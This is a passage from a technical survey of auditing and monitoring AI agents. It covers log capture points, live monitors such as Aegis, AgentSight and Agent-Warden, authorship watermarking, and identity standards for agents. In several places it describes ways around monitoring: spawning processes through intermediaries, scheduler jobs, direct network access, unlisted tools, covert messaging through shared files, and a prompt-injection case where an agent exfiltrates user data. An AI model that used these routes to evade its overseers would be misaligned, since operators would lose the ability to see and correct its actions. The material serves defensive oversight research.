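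Without this assumption, an entry in the harness log alone cannot contradict a claim, because the action it records may never have happened. The auditor needs independent evidence that the action happened and that the agent was responsible. In state C, the gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the model relies on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent it. The model would not need that entry if the gateway reliably recorded which software sent each message.

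### Estimates when a verdict is impossible

A sound rule must be right in every possible world, however unlikely. Financial auditors work to a looser standard, using samples and setting aside errors too small to matter. Zhao deliberately leaves both practices out of the model. For many decisions about an agent, an operator needs to know how likely a violation is but does not need proof.

A run can contain a harmful action even when the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose one run in ten contains a harmful action and the monitor never flags a harmless run. With the detection rate of 0.57 from the earlier example, a run that passes has a 4.6 percent chance of containing a harmful action. A perfect monitor using the same incomplete trail would reduce this only to 4.3 percent, while the original monitor with complete records would reduce it to 0.6 percent.

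An auditor can use sampling to put an upper limit on the share of records a log is missing. If the auditor picks 300 deliveries at random from a complete gateway log and finds all of them in the harness log, they can be about 95 percent confident that the harness log omits fewer than 1 percent of deliveries. The sample has to come from the gateway log because a sample from the harness log can't include the deliveries it omits. Even a gap of less than 1 percent could include most of the harmful emails.

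Another approach is to estimate what happened in the gaps. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) deals with monitors that sometimes switch off to avoid slowing a program down. A statistical model learns how the program normally behaves and fills in the missing events. An agent's operator could use such estimates to decide which runs to investigate. They would be less useful for catching an agent that behaved abnormally during a gap.

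An auditor can also check part of a policy before all the records arrive. The method in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* checks as much of the policy as the current log allows and produces a residual policy containing only the conditions that are still open. The auditor runs the method again when new records arrive. The paper applies the method to 84 clauses on disclosing patient information in the US health privacy rule, HIPAA. It estimates that a program could settle every condition in 17 of them and at least 80 percent of the conditions in another 24. Many of the rest depend on human judgment, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious.

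### Before, during and after a run

How much evidence a monitor has also depends on when it checks the agent. CatchBench tests auditing methods at three points: before a run, when only the agent's configuration exists; during it, when the monitor has the steps so far; and afterwards, when it has the full record. Zhao and colleagues compared 72 methods, from simple rules to language models, on 1,187 configurations and 1,162 recorded runs.

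| When | Task | Measure | Trivial baseline | Range of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Find permissions the task does not need | F1 | 0.601 | 0.020–0.695 |
| During | Predict failure, coding runs | AUC | 0.483 | 0.534–0.818 |
| During | Predict failure, customer-service runs | AUC | 0.498 | 0.541–0.645 |
| After | Name the decisive mistake | Share correct | 0.119 | 0.048–0.452 |
| After | Detect failure, coding runs | AUC | 0.483 | 0.319–0.850 |
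| After | Detect failure, customer-service runs | AUC | 0.498 | 0.490–0.665 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1, and misses and false alarms both lower it. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

Before a run, a monitor can find excessive permissions but cannot know whether the agent will misuse them. The best method, a language model, scored 0.695, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission. The task was also too easy in one of the six data sources, where the tool the agent needed always came first, so a rule that looked only at tool order got a perfect score.

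Only CatchBench's tests during a run vary the amount of evidence while keeping the runs, labels and methods the same. The researchers showed each method the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of a run. On coding tasks, a classifier that used all the structural features scored 0.808 with the first quarter and 0.814 with the whole run, so the remaining three quarters hardly helped. On customer-service tasks, the same classifier rose from 0.635 to 0.665. No method reached 0.70 on those tasks, the level the researchers had set in advance for a useful warning.

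The coding result probably overstates what a live monitor could do. Failed coding runs tended to be shorter, and the number of steps in the first quarter of a run reveals its total length, which a live monitor would not know while the agent is still working. A model that used only the size of the run scored 0.794 at the first-quarter mark.

In a review of 126 failed runs after they had ended, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the step that human annotators had marked as the cause of the failure 45.2 percent of the time. In separate tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50.0 percent. The models received at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may explain some of the mistakes.

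These results complicate the case for putting records first. If a monitor caught only 45 percent of the harmful actions it had good records for, the detection rate in the earlier example would fall from 0.57 to 0.27. Perfect records would then raise it to 0.45, while a perfect monitor would raise it to 0.60. An operator should therefore measure both the records and the monitor before deciding which to fix.

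CatchBench can't supply that figure for harmful actions, since it mostly covers unnecessary permissions and failed tasks. Zhao and colleagues also planted known faults in real runs, but in one set a simple check for signs of editing found every fault. They do not count any of the planted faults as evidence about the methods.

### Recovering authorship from the text

Sometimes only the agents' text is left, for example when someone pastes a report by several agents into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing a record of authorship in the text itself with implicit execution tracing, a form of watermarking that gives each agent its own secret key.

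A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. The tracing method shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text. It then slightly raises some scores and lowers others in a pattern specific to that agent, and restores the original order before the model picks a token. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, this made no clear difference to the number of correct answers.

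The auditor has a registry of the agents' keys. For the token at position $j$, the auditor calculates $x_j(a)$, which measures how well the token fits the pattern of agent $a$. One token is weak evidence, so the method averages over a window of $w$ tokens:

$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The main experiments used windows of 64 tokens. The agent with the highest average in a window is its likely author. The method divides the text where the leading agent's margin over the others shifts and assigns each segment to one agent.

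The researchers tested this on groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each arrangement. The method attributed between 81.8 and 86.7 percent of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone got fewer than a third right. Two older watermarking schemes, adapted to give each agent a key, got about 74 to 84 percent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having any watermark at all.

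In a second experiment, a small language model had the harder task of identifying which agent was responsible for a failure. With the agents' names in the transcript, it was right in 33 to 54 percent of cases, depending on how the researchers posed the question. When they removed the names and used tracing to recover them, accuracy fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 percent. Without tracing, it was at most 4.2 percent. These figures measure how often the model blamed the right agent, so they don't show a drop in token attribution from above 80 percent. An auditor could use the model's answer with tracing to decide where to look first, but it would be wrong about three times in four.

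Ordinary changes to the text weaken the signal moderately. Translating it into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by 5.3 percent, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text reduced it by 5.6 percent. Hiding names and email addresses made little difference. The method assumes that the agents cooperate, and the researchers did not test it against attempts to remove the signal or forge another agent's. It must also be in place before the agents write anything, and whoever runs the model must be able to change its token scores.

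Tracing restores only part of a trail, even when it works. It can recover the order of the segments in the final text, but not which agents communicated with each other. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that tracing cannot check whether an action complied with a policy or repair altered records. If an agent deletes a file without writing about it, there is no text to analyze.

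Tracing would not settle the unexplained fourth email in Zhao's case either, even if the firm had kept its text. The method always assigns a passage to one of the registered agents, so it is not designed to detect text written by a person. And even if the agent wrote the email, a person could still have sent it.

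## Where an agent's actions can be recorded

To estimate what a harness log omits, an auditor needs a second record made outside the harness. Software can record an agent's actions in up to six places: the interface to the model, the harness, a proxy in front of the tools, the operating system, the network exit and the service that the action affects. Most actions pass through only some of these. For example, deleting a local file doesn't use the network, and a tool hosted by another company may run without starting any process on the agent's machine.

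### The model interface

Everything the model receives and returns crosses one connection. The provider can log it on its own servers, or the operator can route it through a proxy, as *ElephantBroker* (2026) does with a separate server that scans each prompt and reply. A program on the agent's machine can also copy the text before encryption and after decryption. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) does this without changing the harness, by attaching probes to the read and write functions of encryption libraries such as OpenSSL.

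The record contains the user's request, the standing instructions and every tool call the model proposed. It may include calls that a check in the harness missed, which is one reason *ElephantBroker* has a proxy as well as a harness check. As in the email example, the record can't show directly whether a call ran, because the only evidence it contains of that is the output that the harness puts into the next prompt.

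Many models also write reasoning text before they answer, which may show why the model chose an action. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than before. In some systems, such as Codex, the harness receives only a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block, so a copy made on the agent's machine contains only those two items.

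### The harness

A harness can write a record whenever it handles a tool call, and many harnesses let an operator add code, called a hook, at that point. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes such hooks in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain, CrewAI and OpenClaw. The harness runs the hook before the tool and waits for its result. Because the hook is part of the harness, it still runs when text tricks the model into requesting a harmful call.

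The harness can record the most about a run's purpose. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and three similar agents. The message list in such a harness typically contains the whole exchange, including the intermediate reasoning. Timers and incoming web requests can also start these agents, so a log of user messages alone would omit the cause of some actions.

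Many harnesses make little use of this position. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found no security log in 40 percent of the projects it examined. Another 20 percent kept structured records with times, user identities and details of each operation, and 5 percent had logs designed to reveal tampering.

Whoever develops or runs the harness controls its log. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes untrusted input. An attacker who took over the harness could probably edit a log kept at that level.

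As with the script that emailed the contract, the harness log can't show what a program did after a command started it.

### A proxy in front of the tools

A company can put a gateway between its agents and the servers that provide their tools. The gateway can record the full arguments and result of each call, along with the token sent with it, across many different harnesses. If a central team runs the gateway, the developers of an individual agent can't switch off the gateway's log.

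The gateway has no access to the conversation behind a call unless the harness sends it. It also has no record of calls to tools built into the harness, such as a file editor or a command line, because those calls never leave the agent's machine.

### The operating system

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Each such request is a system call. A record of system calls can therefore cover scripts that the harness launched but did not log. The machine's administrator controls this record.

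*ExecWeave* (2026) offers two methods for recording an agent's processes, file activity and network connections, and they differ in how much they capture. The portable method takes periodic snapshots of running processes and connections, so it misses any that start and end between snapshots. It also receives notices of file changes, but these do not identify the process responsible. The other method, for Linux, uses a tool called strace to follow a process and its descendants and link each supported file or network call to the process that made it. The strace record shows that a process opened a file and whether it could write to it, but not which bytes it read or wrote.

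Newer tools use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares these tools with auditd, the older Linux audit service, which records system calls and changes to chosen files. Tracee, one of the eBPF tools, can also record which container a process ran in. This would help an auditor tell apart the actions of agents that share a machine, if each agent has its own container.

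These records contain very little about why an action was taken. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a detector whose kernel data consist of counts and ratios for 14 types of system call. The ratio of writes to reads is included because a process that steals data tends to write far more than it reads. A process that uploads a report at the user's request might produce a similar ratio.

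### The network exit and the target service

Traffic from a company's machines usually leaves through a firewall or proxy, which can record the time, the source machine, the destination and the amount of data. The contents are normally encrypted, so the log doesn't include them unless the proxy decrypts them. If several agents share one machine, its address doesn't show which agent made a connection. The network team or a cloud provider controls this log.

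The target service can record the effect itself, such as a deleted row or an accepted email. Its log is an independent record when neither the agent nor its harness can write to it. But the service may be able to identify the sender only by an account name. It may also belong to another company that has no duty to share its log.

### One command at six capture points

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn a spreadsheet into a PDF. The agent finds a conversion script online and runs it with the command `python3 make_pdf.py figures.csv`. The script creates the PDF, but it also reads the user's cloud password file and sends the contents to an outside server. The table shows what each capture point could record in this case.

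| Capture point | Record of the command |
|---|---|
| Model interface | The user's request and the proposed command, with the identifier call-7 |
| Harness | call-7 ran at 14:03:07 and succeeded, with the output "PDF written" |
| Tool proxy | Nothing, because the command line is built into the harness |
| Operating system | Process 4121 opened the spreadsheet and the password file, wrote a PDF and connected to an outside address |
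| Network exit | The agent's machine sent 2 kilobytes to that address |
| Target service | An upload, in a log that the attacker owns |

The harness log contains the stated purpose and a successful result. The operating system's record shows the theft, but not that the process was only supposed to convert a spreadsheet. Many legitimate scripts also read a cloud password file and then connect to an outside server. Zheng and colleagues call this separation between purpose and effect a semantic gap.

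A correlation identifier links records of the same action. When the harness starts the command, it can store the process number, 4121, next to call-7. The operating system records each process's number and its parent's, so an auditor can collect everything that 4121 and its descendants did and assign it to call-7. The auditor also needs each process's start time because Linux reuses process numbers. The firewall doesn't record process numbers, but the time, destination and port of the connection will usually identify the matching entry. The auditor can then see that a request for a PDF led to a password file being read.

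A request to one of the company's own services could carry the identifier in a header, and the service could log it. This works only if the program sending the request adds the header, which a downloaded script would not normally do.

*Agent libOS* (2026) has the software that runs the agent record these links as each event occurs. The records connect the model call to the tool, the system call, any human decision and the resource affected. The software also checks each chain and lists any missing links. The links show which operation led to which, but do not establish that the user's request was the reason for an action. They also don't cover programs on the same machine that run outside Agent libOS.

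### What OpenTelemetry and the Model Context Protocol record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for records of this kind. It represents a piece of work as a trace made up of spans, each a timed entry for one operation. All the spans in a trace share an identifier, and each span can also include its parent's identifier, so a tool call can appear beneath the model call that produced it. The standard's conventions for generative AI set common names for the fields that describe models, agents and tools.

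In the versions of the conventions published in late 2025, developers had to opt in to recording the text of prompts and replies and the arguments and results of tool calls. A trace with only the default fields could therefore show that an agent called an email tool but not whom it wrote to, so no one could tell from the trace whether the agent had followed a rule about recipients.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also notes that OpenTelemetry's AI spans have times, component roles and tool-call identifiers, but no fields for how far to trust a piece of text, what the harness dropped when it shortened a conversation, or how often the agent has used an approval. To measure the effect of these omissions, the paper compares three kinds of record on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with planted faults.

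| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry AI spans | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| The paper's fuller record | 98.3% | 0% |

The OpenTelemetry spans had no lasting record of approvals, so the check raised false alarms about privileged actions that somebody had approved. The comparison favors the fuller record because the researchers designed that record to capture the kinds of faults they planted, such as a reused approval and a rule lost when a conversation was shortened. The figures show that default spans can't reveal these faults, but they don't measure how common the faults are in real use.

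The Model Context Protocol specifies even less about logging. Its June 2025 specification lets a tool server send log messages to the client, each with a severity level and whatever data the server's developer chooses, but this feature is optional. The messages go to the agent's side of the connection, where the harness may or may not store them. The specification advises clients to log tool use for audit but doesn't define a format for those records.

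### Joining records without a shared identifier

When the harness doesn't supply an identifier, a monitor has to infer which system calls belong to which model reply. AgentSight does this by following the agent's process and all its descendants, looking for activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matching file names, web addresses and commands in the reply against the arguments of later system calls. It then uses a second language model to assess whether the combined trace looks suspicious.

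In one test, the researchers had an agent download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. The test shows that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how often it links an action to the wrong reply. The short time window could cause mistakes when two agents work in parallel or a script waits a minute before acting.

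AgentSight slowed three Claude Code tasks by 0.4, 3.4 and 4.9 percent, an average of 2.9 percent. The researchers ran each task only three times with the monitor and three times without it.

Process descent does not reveal a connection that runs through a file. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks such connections by having the kernel mark the agent's process and pass the mark on. A file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it, and keeps it if renamed. Any process that reads the marked file gets the mark too.

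In an experiment by Cui and colleagues, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script on the same machine later read it. Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two types of processor and two versions of the software. Langfuse, which records what an instrumented application reports, had no record of the second script, though the researchers point out that it could have followed the chain if both scripts had passed along a shared identifier. Agent-Warden slowed the machine by an average of 0.2 to 3.5 percent, depending on the processor and software version.

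The researchers wrote the scenario themselves and knew which chain to expect, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the system would handle messier activity. The marks can also spread too far, because when a marked process ends, the system treats its parent as influenced by it, even if the parent never used its output. Agent-Warden does not record prompts, so an auditor would still need the harness log to find out what the agent was supposed to do.

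### Complete mediation

A missing log entry is evidence that an action didn't happen only if the action could not have bypassed the recording point. An audit trail therefore needs every in-scope action to pass through that point, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder required a system to check every access to every object, and Tallam extends this principle to every step of an agent's loop. The right recording point depends on the action. A mail gateway, for example, may mediate every email, but it can't mediate file deletions.

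*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a design for financial firms in which a single piece of code, the gate, mediates every tool call. The gate starts a tool only after checking the agent's authorization, the boundaries on its activity and the policy behind the call. If a check fails, the gate records the failure and does not start the tool. The paper proves that the ledger therefore contains a completion record for a tool call if and only if the call passed all three checks. The proof assumes there is no other way to start a tool, and the paper warns that a faulty integration could create one.

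Direct network access is the simplest way around a recording point. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that intercepts tool calls and also wraps common Python libraries for sending web requests. The wrapper covers a tool whose code contacts a website through one of those libraries, but not a script that starts a separate download program. An operator can prevent this by blocking all outgoing connections except those to the proxy, and the firewall can then record any attempt to bypass the proxy.

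Even a monitor that follows an agent's child processes can miss some of the processes the agent causes to run. Cui and colleagues warn that an agent can start a process through an intermediary that exits at once, which breaks the visible link between the process and the agent. An agent could also add a job to the machine's scheduler, which would later start the job itself. A monitor that followed only the agent's descendants would miss that job.

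Some gateways exempt tools they don't recognize from their policies. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a Model Context Protocol gateway whose runtime check looks up each tool in a store of descriptions. If the tool isn't there, the check treats the call as out of scope and doesn't apply the policy. This default is risky for agents that can extend themselves. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer over a million skills, which are add-on instructions for OpenClaw-style agents and may include programs. Refusing unlisted tools would be safer, but somebody would have to approve each new one.

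Messages between agents can also bypass the recording point. Two agents on one machine can exchange instructions through a shared file without either making a call that looks like a message. Agent-Warden can follow ordinary files, but it does not yet cover shared memory or pipes, which are direct channels between processes. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, could provide a place to check messages, but *Before the Tool Call* only proposes a hook there.

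### The Aegis gateway

Aegis, the live monitor described earlier, shows that a checkpoint is appealing but hard to test. (It is unrelated to the Model Context Protocol gateway of the same name.) Yuan, Su and Zhao built Aegis to work with 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go (*AEGIS*, 2026). A small library inside the agent's program intercepts each reply from the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway server.

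The gateway extracts all text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack, such as database injection or access to password files, and then applies the company's policies. If it holds a call for a person to review, the agent waits for up to five minutes. The gateway records each decision in a signed log.

The results given earlier come from this paper: the gateway blocked all 48 curated attacks, flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that contained an "or" condition, so the false alarm rate could be much higher for an agent that often writes such queries. Yuan and colleagues measured the delay on a local installation, so a gateway in another data center would probably take longer.

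Aegis detected all 48 attacks, but they were not a random sample of those an agent might face. The researchers derived them from documented techniques, which the patterns are also meant to detect, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Even with a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6 percent. Only two of the attacks tested data theft, and only one of the 22 patterns covers it. Nian and colleagues, who rely on these results and two of whom co-wrote the Aegis paper, say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

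The test also measured only how well Aegis judges the calls that reach it, which is $r$ in the earlier formula for the detection rate. The share of harmful actions that left a record, $c$, remains unknown. Yuan and colleagues exclude attacks that bypass their library, such as a direct request from outside the instrumented program. The PDF command would reach Aegis, but it contains no suspicious address or file path, so Aegis would probably allow it. The signed log would then record the command accurately without showing that passwords were stolen.

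## How an agent gets an identity and what records its credentials leave

A service that receives a request can record only the identity that comes with it. If five agents share one mail account, the mail gateway's log shows the account but not which agent used it. An operator can avoid this by giving each agent its own identity and a credential to prove it. The systems that issue and check the credential can then write their own records, which an auditor can compare with the harness log.

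The simplest case is an agent that acts in its own name. Suppose a company has an agent that checks supplier invoices every night with no user present, and runs eight identical copies of it to finish faster. The company discovers that one of the copies changed a supplier's bank details at 02:14, and it wants to know which copy did so and why.

### The model, the agent and the running copy

An AI system's identity can refer to the trained model, the configured agent or the running process, which engineers call a workload. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes these three and adds delegated identity, for authority that comes from a person or organization.

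| Identity | What defines it | Question a log could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights and architecture | Did the errors begin after a change of model? |
| Deployed agent | Instructions, tools and credentials | Which agent changed the bank details, and under which instructions? |
| Running instance | One process on one machine | Which of the eight copies made the change? |

All eight copies use the same model, and agents at other companies may use it too, so the model's name doesn't identify any one copy. The name is also hard to verify. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, a developer's written description of a model, doesn't cryptographically guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

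An agent's configuration can change while its name stays the same. If the company rewrites the instructions on Tuesday, a log with only the name "invoice agent" won't show which instructions applied on Monday. Zhao considers how an auditor could check an operator's claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented". The run's records would have to identify the model, the tool descriptions used with it and the version of each control, such as an approval gate. The auditor would then compare these with the versions that were supposed to be in force.

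Workload identity shows which execution of a process made a request, on which machine and under which cloud account. Otsuka and colleagues say that it "authenticates the container and not the content". It can show that a request came from a trusted process, but not whether a forged invoice led the process to make it.

Standards documents do not always distinguish an agent from its copies. The charter of the IETF's workload identity working group (WIMSE), in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, defines a workload as a running instance of software. The group's later architecture draft allows one workload to include several running instances. Under that definition, all eight copies of the invoice agent could share an identifier, and a log would need another field to tell them apart. The charter also excludes static software identities, so a workload identifier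 need not show which version of the agent was running.

### From a running process to an access token

An agent with a password has to store it somewhere, and anyone who finds it can use it. Workload identity instead starts by checking the running process. Companies already use a mature standard for this, SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), with ordinary server software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, applies SPIFFE to agents and combines it with OAuth.

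When a new copy of the invoice agent starts, a provisioning service gathers evidence about it, such as the platform it runs on, its configuration and a measurement of its software. Engineers call this attestation. The service then compares the evidence with the company's policy. A low-risk agent may need only one piece of evidence, while a riskier agent may need several independent pieces, including proof from the machine's hardware.

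If the copy passes, an issuer gives it a certificate or a signed token. This credential contains an expiry time and the agent's identifier. In SPIFFE, the identifier consists of a trust domain, such as the company, and a path, such as finance/invoice-agent. A certificate also has a matching private key, which the process holds and uses to prove that the certificate is its own. The draft forbids giving the model access to any credential, because malicious text could trick the model into revealing it, so the harness has to hold the credentials.

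The issuer renews each credential before it expires. If certificates last an hour, eight copies of an agent that each work for six hours will produce about 48 issuing records. These records show roughly when each copy was running. If a harness log suddenly stops, an auditor could use them to check whether the process stopped too.

The certificate identifies the agent but does not give it permission to change supplier records. To get permission, the copy presents the certificate to the authorization server, which applies the company's policy and returns an access token. In a common format, the token contains the agent's identifier, the service the token is for, and its scope, which is the set of actions it permits.

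The copy sends the token to the supplier database with its request. If the token is self-contained, the database can check the signature itself, and the authorization server has no record of the request. If the token is only a reference, the database has to query the authorization server to find out what the token permits, and that server can log each query. There may still be fewer queries than requests, because the database can reuse an earlier answer for a while.

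Access ends when the token expires or someone revokes it. The issuing record already contains the expiry time, so expiry doesn't need its own log entry. A revocation must be logged, and an auditor may also need to know when each service received notice of it. Under the draft, services may subscribe to revocation notices and must stop accepting a token once they receive a notice for it. A service that hasn't subscribed could keep accepting a self-contained token until it expires. Even if the company had revoked the invoice agent's token at 02:10, the change at 02:14 could still have gone through.

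The table lists what each system is in a position to record.

| Step | Writer | Available fields |
|---|---|---|
| Check the process | Provisioning service | Machine, software measurement, configuration, result |
| Issue the credential | Credential issuer | Agent identifier, serial number, issue and expiry times |
| Issue the access token | Authorization server | Agent identifier, certificate used, target service, scope, token identifier, expiry |
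| Use the token | Target service | Agent identifier, token identifier, action, decision, time |
| Revoke access | Issuer or authorization server, and each service notified | Credential or token, cause, time |

With these records, the company could trace the change to one copy. The database log would show the token's identifier. The authorization server's log would show which certificate the agent had used to get that token, and the issuer's log would show which process had received the certificate. The auditor could then open that copy's harness log and find the invoice it was reading at 02:14. If the authorization server had stored only the agent's name, the company could not tell which of the eight copies had made the change.

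The database should log an identifier or hash of the token rather than the full token, as Kasselman and colleagues recommend, because anyone who can read full tokens in a log may be able to use them.

A proxy between the agent and the service can also obscure which agent made a request. Two programs can exchange certificates when they set up an encrypted connection. A proxy or load balancer often ends that connection and opens a new one to the service, so the service receives the proxy's certificate and may log the proxy as the caller. To carry the agent's identity past the proxy, the draft suggests that the agent either attach a short signed token to each request or sign parts of the request itself.

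Some older systems do not accept these certificates or tokens. The agent then has to exchange its credential for one that the older system accepts, and that system's log may contain only the second credential. The record of the exchange connects the two credentials, so an operator who doesn't keep it can't trace the second one to the agent.

Handling a credential does not by itself require any of these systems to keep a lasting record. Munoz (2026) observes in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* that each step produces short-lived evidence, such as a signature on a connection, but the decision to allow the action leaves no durable signed record. Munoz proposes a signed record of each decision, called a Permit, whose identifier the access token can carry. A Permit can include a fingerprint of the agent's credential, which could distinguish the eight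 copies, but the format does not require one. Munoz's employer, Keel API, has an interest in the proposal because the draft builds on Keel's own Permit format.

### One key shared by several agents

Many agents use a static API key, a fixed string that a service accepts as proof of permission. Suppose the company gives one key to the invoice agent and four others, and each agent runs as eight copies. The agents' access to the supplier database doesn't change, but the database log now contains the same key for all 40 copies.

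The service may have recorded who created the key and when, but it has no record of the company copying the key into a second agent's settings or a developer pasting it into a script. An auditor could try to narrow down the 40 candidates by network address or time, though agents on the same machine may share an address.

A shared key also makes it harder to respond to an incident. If the company cancels the key, it cuts off all five agents, including the four that did not misuse it. If it leaves the key active while it investigates, the misuse can continue.

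Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because a key does not convey an identity, anyone who holds it can use it, and keys usually last a long time and are hard to replace. Giving each agent its own key would partly solve the first problem, because the database could then distinguish the invoice agent from the other four. The database still couldn't distinguish the eight copies from one another, or the agent from someone who had copied its key.

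Shared API keys seem to be widespread, but it is unclear exactly how common they are. Otsuka and colleagues, citing another study, report that only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, and give a figure of 45.6 percent for shared API keys. Their wording leaves open whether the 45.6 percent is a share of all organizations or only of those that do not treat agents as identities.

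An analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies found 144 of them for every human identity. The ratio includes every kind of software account, not just agents, but it indicates how many credentials an auditor may have to sort through to find those that belong to agents.

### The AIMS draft

The framework in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. It treats an agent as a workload and describes the functions needed to manage its identity, which a company could put in one product or spread over several. The components form a stack:

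- **Identifier:** a unique name for each agent.
- **Credentials:** cryptographic proof that the agent owns the identifier.
- **Provisioning:** delivery and renewal of credentials, including the check on the process.
- **Authentication:** how the agent proves its identity to models, tools and services.
- **Authorization:** how a system decides what the agent may do.
- **Observability and remediation:** records of the agent's behavior, and changes to its access when risks change.
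- **Policy:** the rules and settings for all of these.
- **Compliance:** measurement of the system against its policy.

AIMS defines no new protocol. Lombardo explains in *Assembly Required* that the drafters thought most of the necessary identity standards already existed, but that no one had explained how to combine them for agents. The draft also leaves policy formats and compliance criteria to each deployment.

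Section 11 of the draft requires durable, tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions and of any later steps to restrict access. Each log must contain at least seven kinds of information. For the invoice agent's change at 02:14, they might look like this:

| Required information | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | finance/invoice-agent |
| User or system it acts for, if any | None |
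| Resource or tool | Supplier database |
| Action requested and decision | Update supplier record, allowed |
| Time and correlation identifier | 02:14:09, run-881 |
| State of the process or risk level behind the decision | Approved software, low risk |
| Revocation or other remedy, and its cause | None |

The entry has everything the draft requires, but it doesn't show which supplier's record the agent changed or what the new account number was. Zhao found the same gap for the recipient of an email. The entry also doesn't show whether the update succeeded, since the list requires only the request and the decision. Unless the correlation identifier is unique to one copy, the entry doesn't show which of the eight copies made the request.

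The list is a minimum, and other parts of Section 11 require more. Deployments must keep enough information "to reconstruct agent behavior and authorization context after execution", which would be hard to do for a payment without the account number. But a developer who builds a log from the list alone could reasonably believe the log complies. Zhao points out that guidelines from OWASP, a software security organization, do recommend logging the arguments. Adding the arguments to the list would remove the ambiguity but would also put more personal and confidential data into the log.

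AIMS already includes tools that could tie a permission to particular arguments. One is the transaction token, which a service can obtain in exchange for an ordinary access token and pass between its internal parts. It contains a unique transaction identifier and can include details such as a payment amount, and nobody can use it for the same transaction with a different amount. Another is the signed request, whose signature covers a hash of the contents.

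An auditor can't read an account number from a digest, so the digest alone wouldn't show where the company's money went. The auditor can use it to confirm that a saved copy of the request is genuine. Munoz's Permit also commits to the request by storing a hash of its contents. An operator who relies on either method still has to store the arguments somewhere.

In a September 2026 mailing-list thread, members of the IETF working group discussed how to bind a permission to the specific arguments of a tool call.

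### The status of the draft

Kasselman and colleagues published the first version of the draft in March 2026, with engineers from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Engineers from OpenAI and Okta had joined them by the third revision in July. The WIMSE working group has since adopted the work. The IETF's status page, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as the replacement for the original draft. Zhao cites version 00 of the replacement, which keeps the seven fields.

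Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the draft, which may still change a great deal. The draft is not an IETF standard, and its "MUST" requirements bind only those who choose to implement it. Much of what it builds on is also unfinished. At the IETF's July 2026 meeting, the working group's documents on workload identifiers, credentials and proof tokens were all still drafts, although the one on credentials had reached its last call for comments.

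According to the minutes of a June 2026 IETF meeting, Yaron Sheffer, a member of the group, supported taking on the work but said that the draft "feels more like shopping list of standards". His main concern was that it did not make clear how workload identity and OAuth interact, especially over authorization. An auditor tracing activity from the database to one copy of the invoice agent has to link an OAuth token to a workload certificate. The authorization server has to record which certificate led to which token, and none of the seven fields requires it to.

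In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues rated AIMS a partial solution and noted that its security sections had not yet been written. The July version has a security section, but it mostly refers readers to the security advice in the standards that AIMS combines.

### Guidance and products

NIST, the US government's standards agency, is working on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which helps organizations apply security standards. Otsuka and colleagues report that the center has published a concept paper with five focus areas but no implementation guidance. They consider the paper useful for orientation, but an operator could not derive a log format from it.

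Companies have started to sell parts of the system anyway. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake let customers' software authenticate to their platforms with short-lived workload credentials instead of static API keys. A model provider could then log which workload called the model. These credentials would not identify the agent to the company's supplier database, which has to check separate ones.

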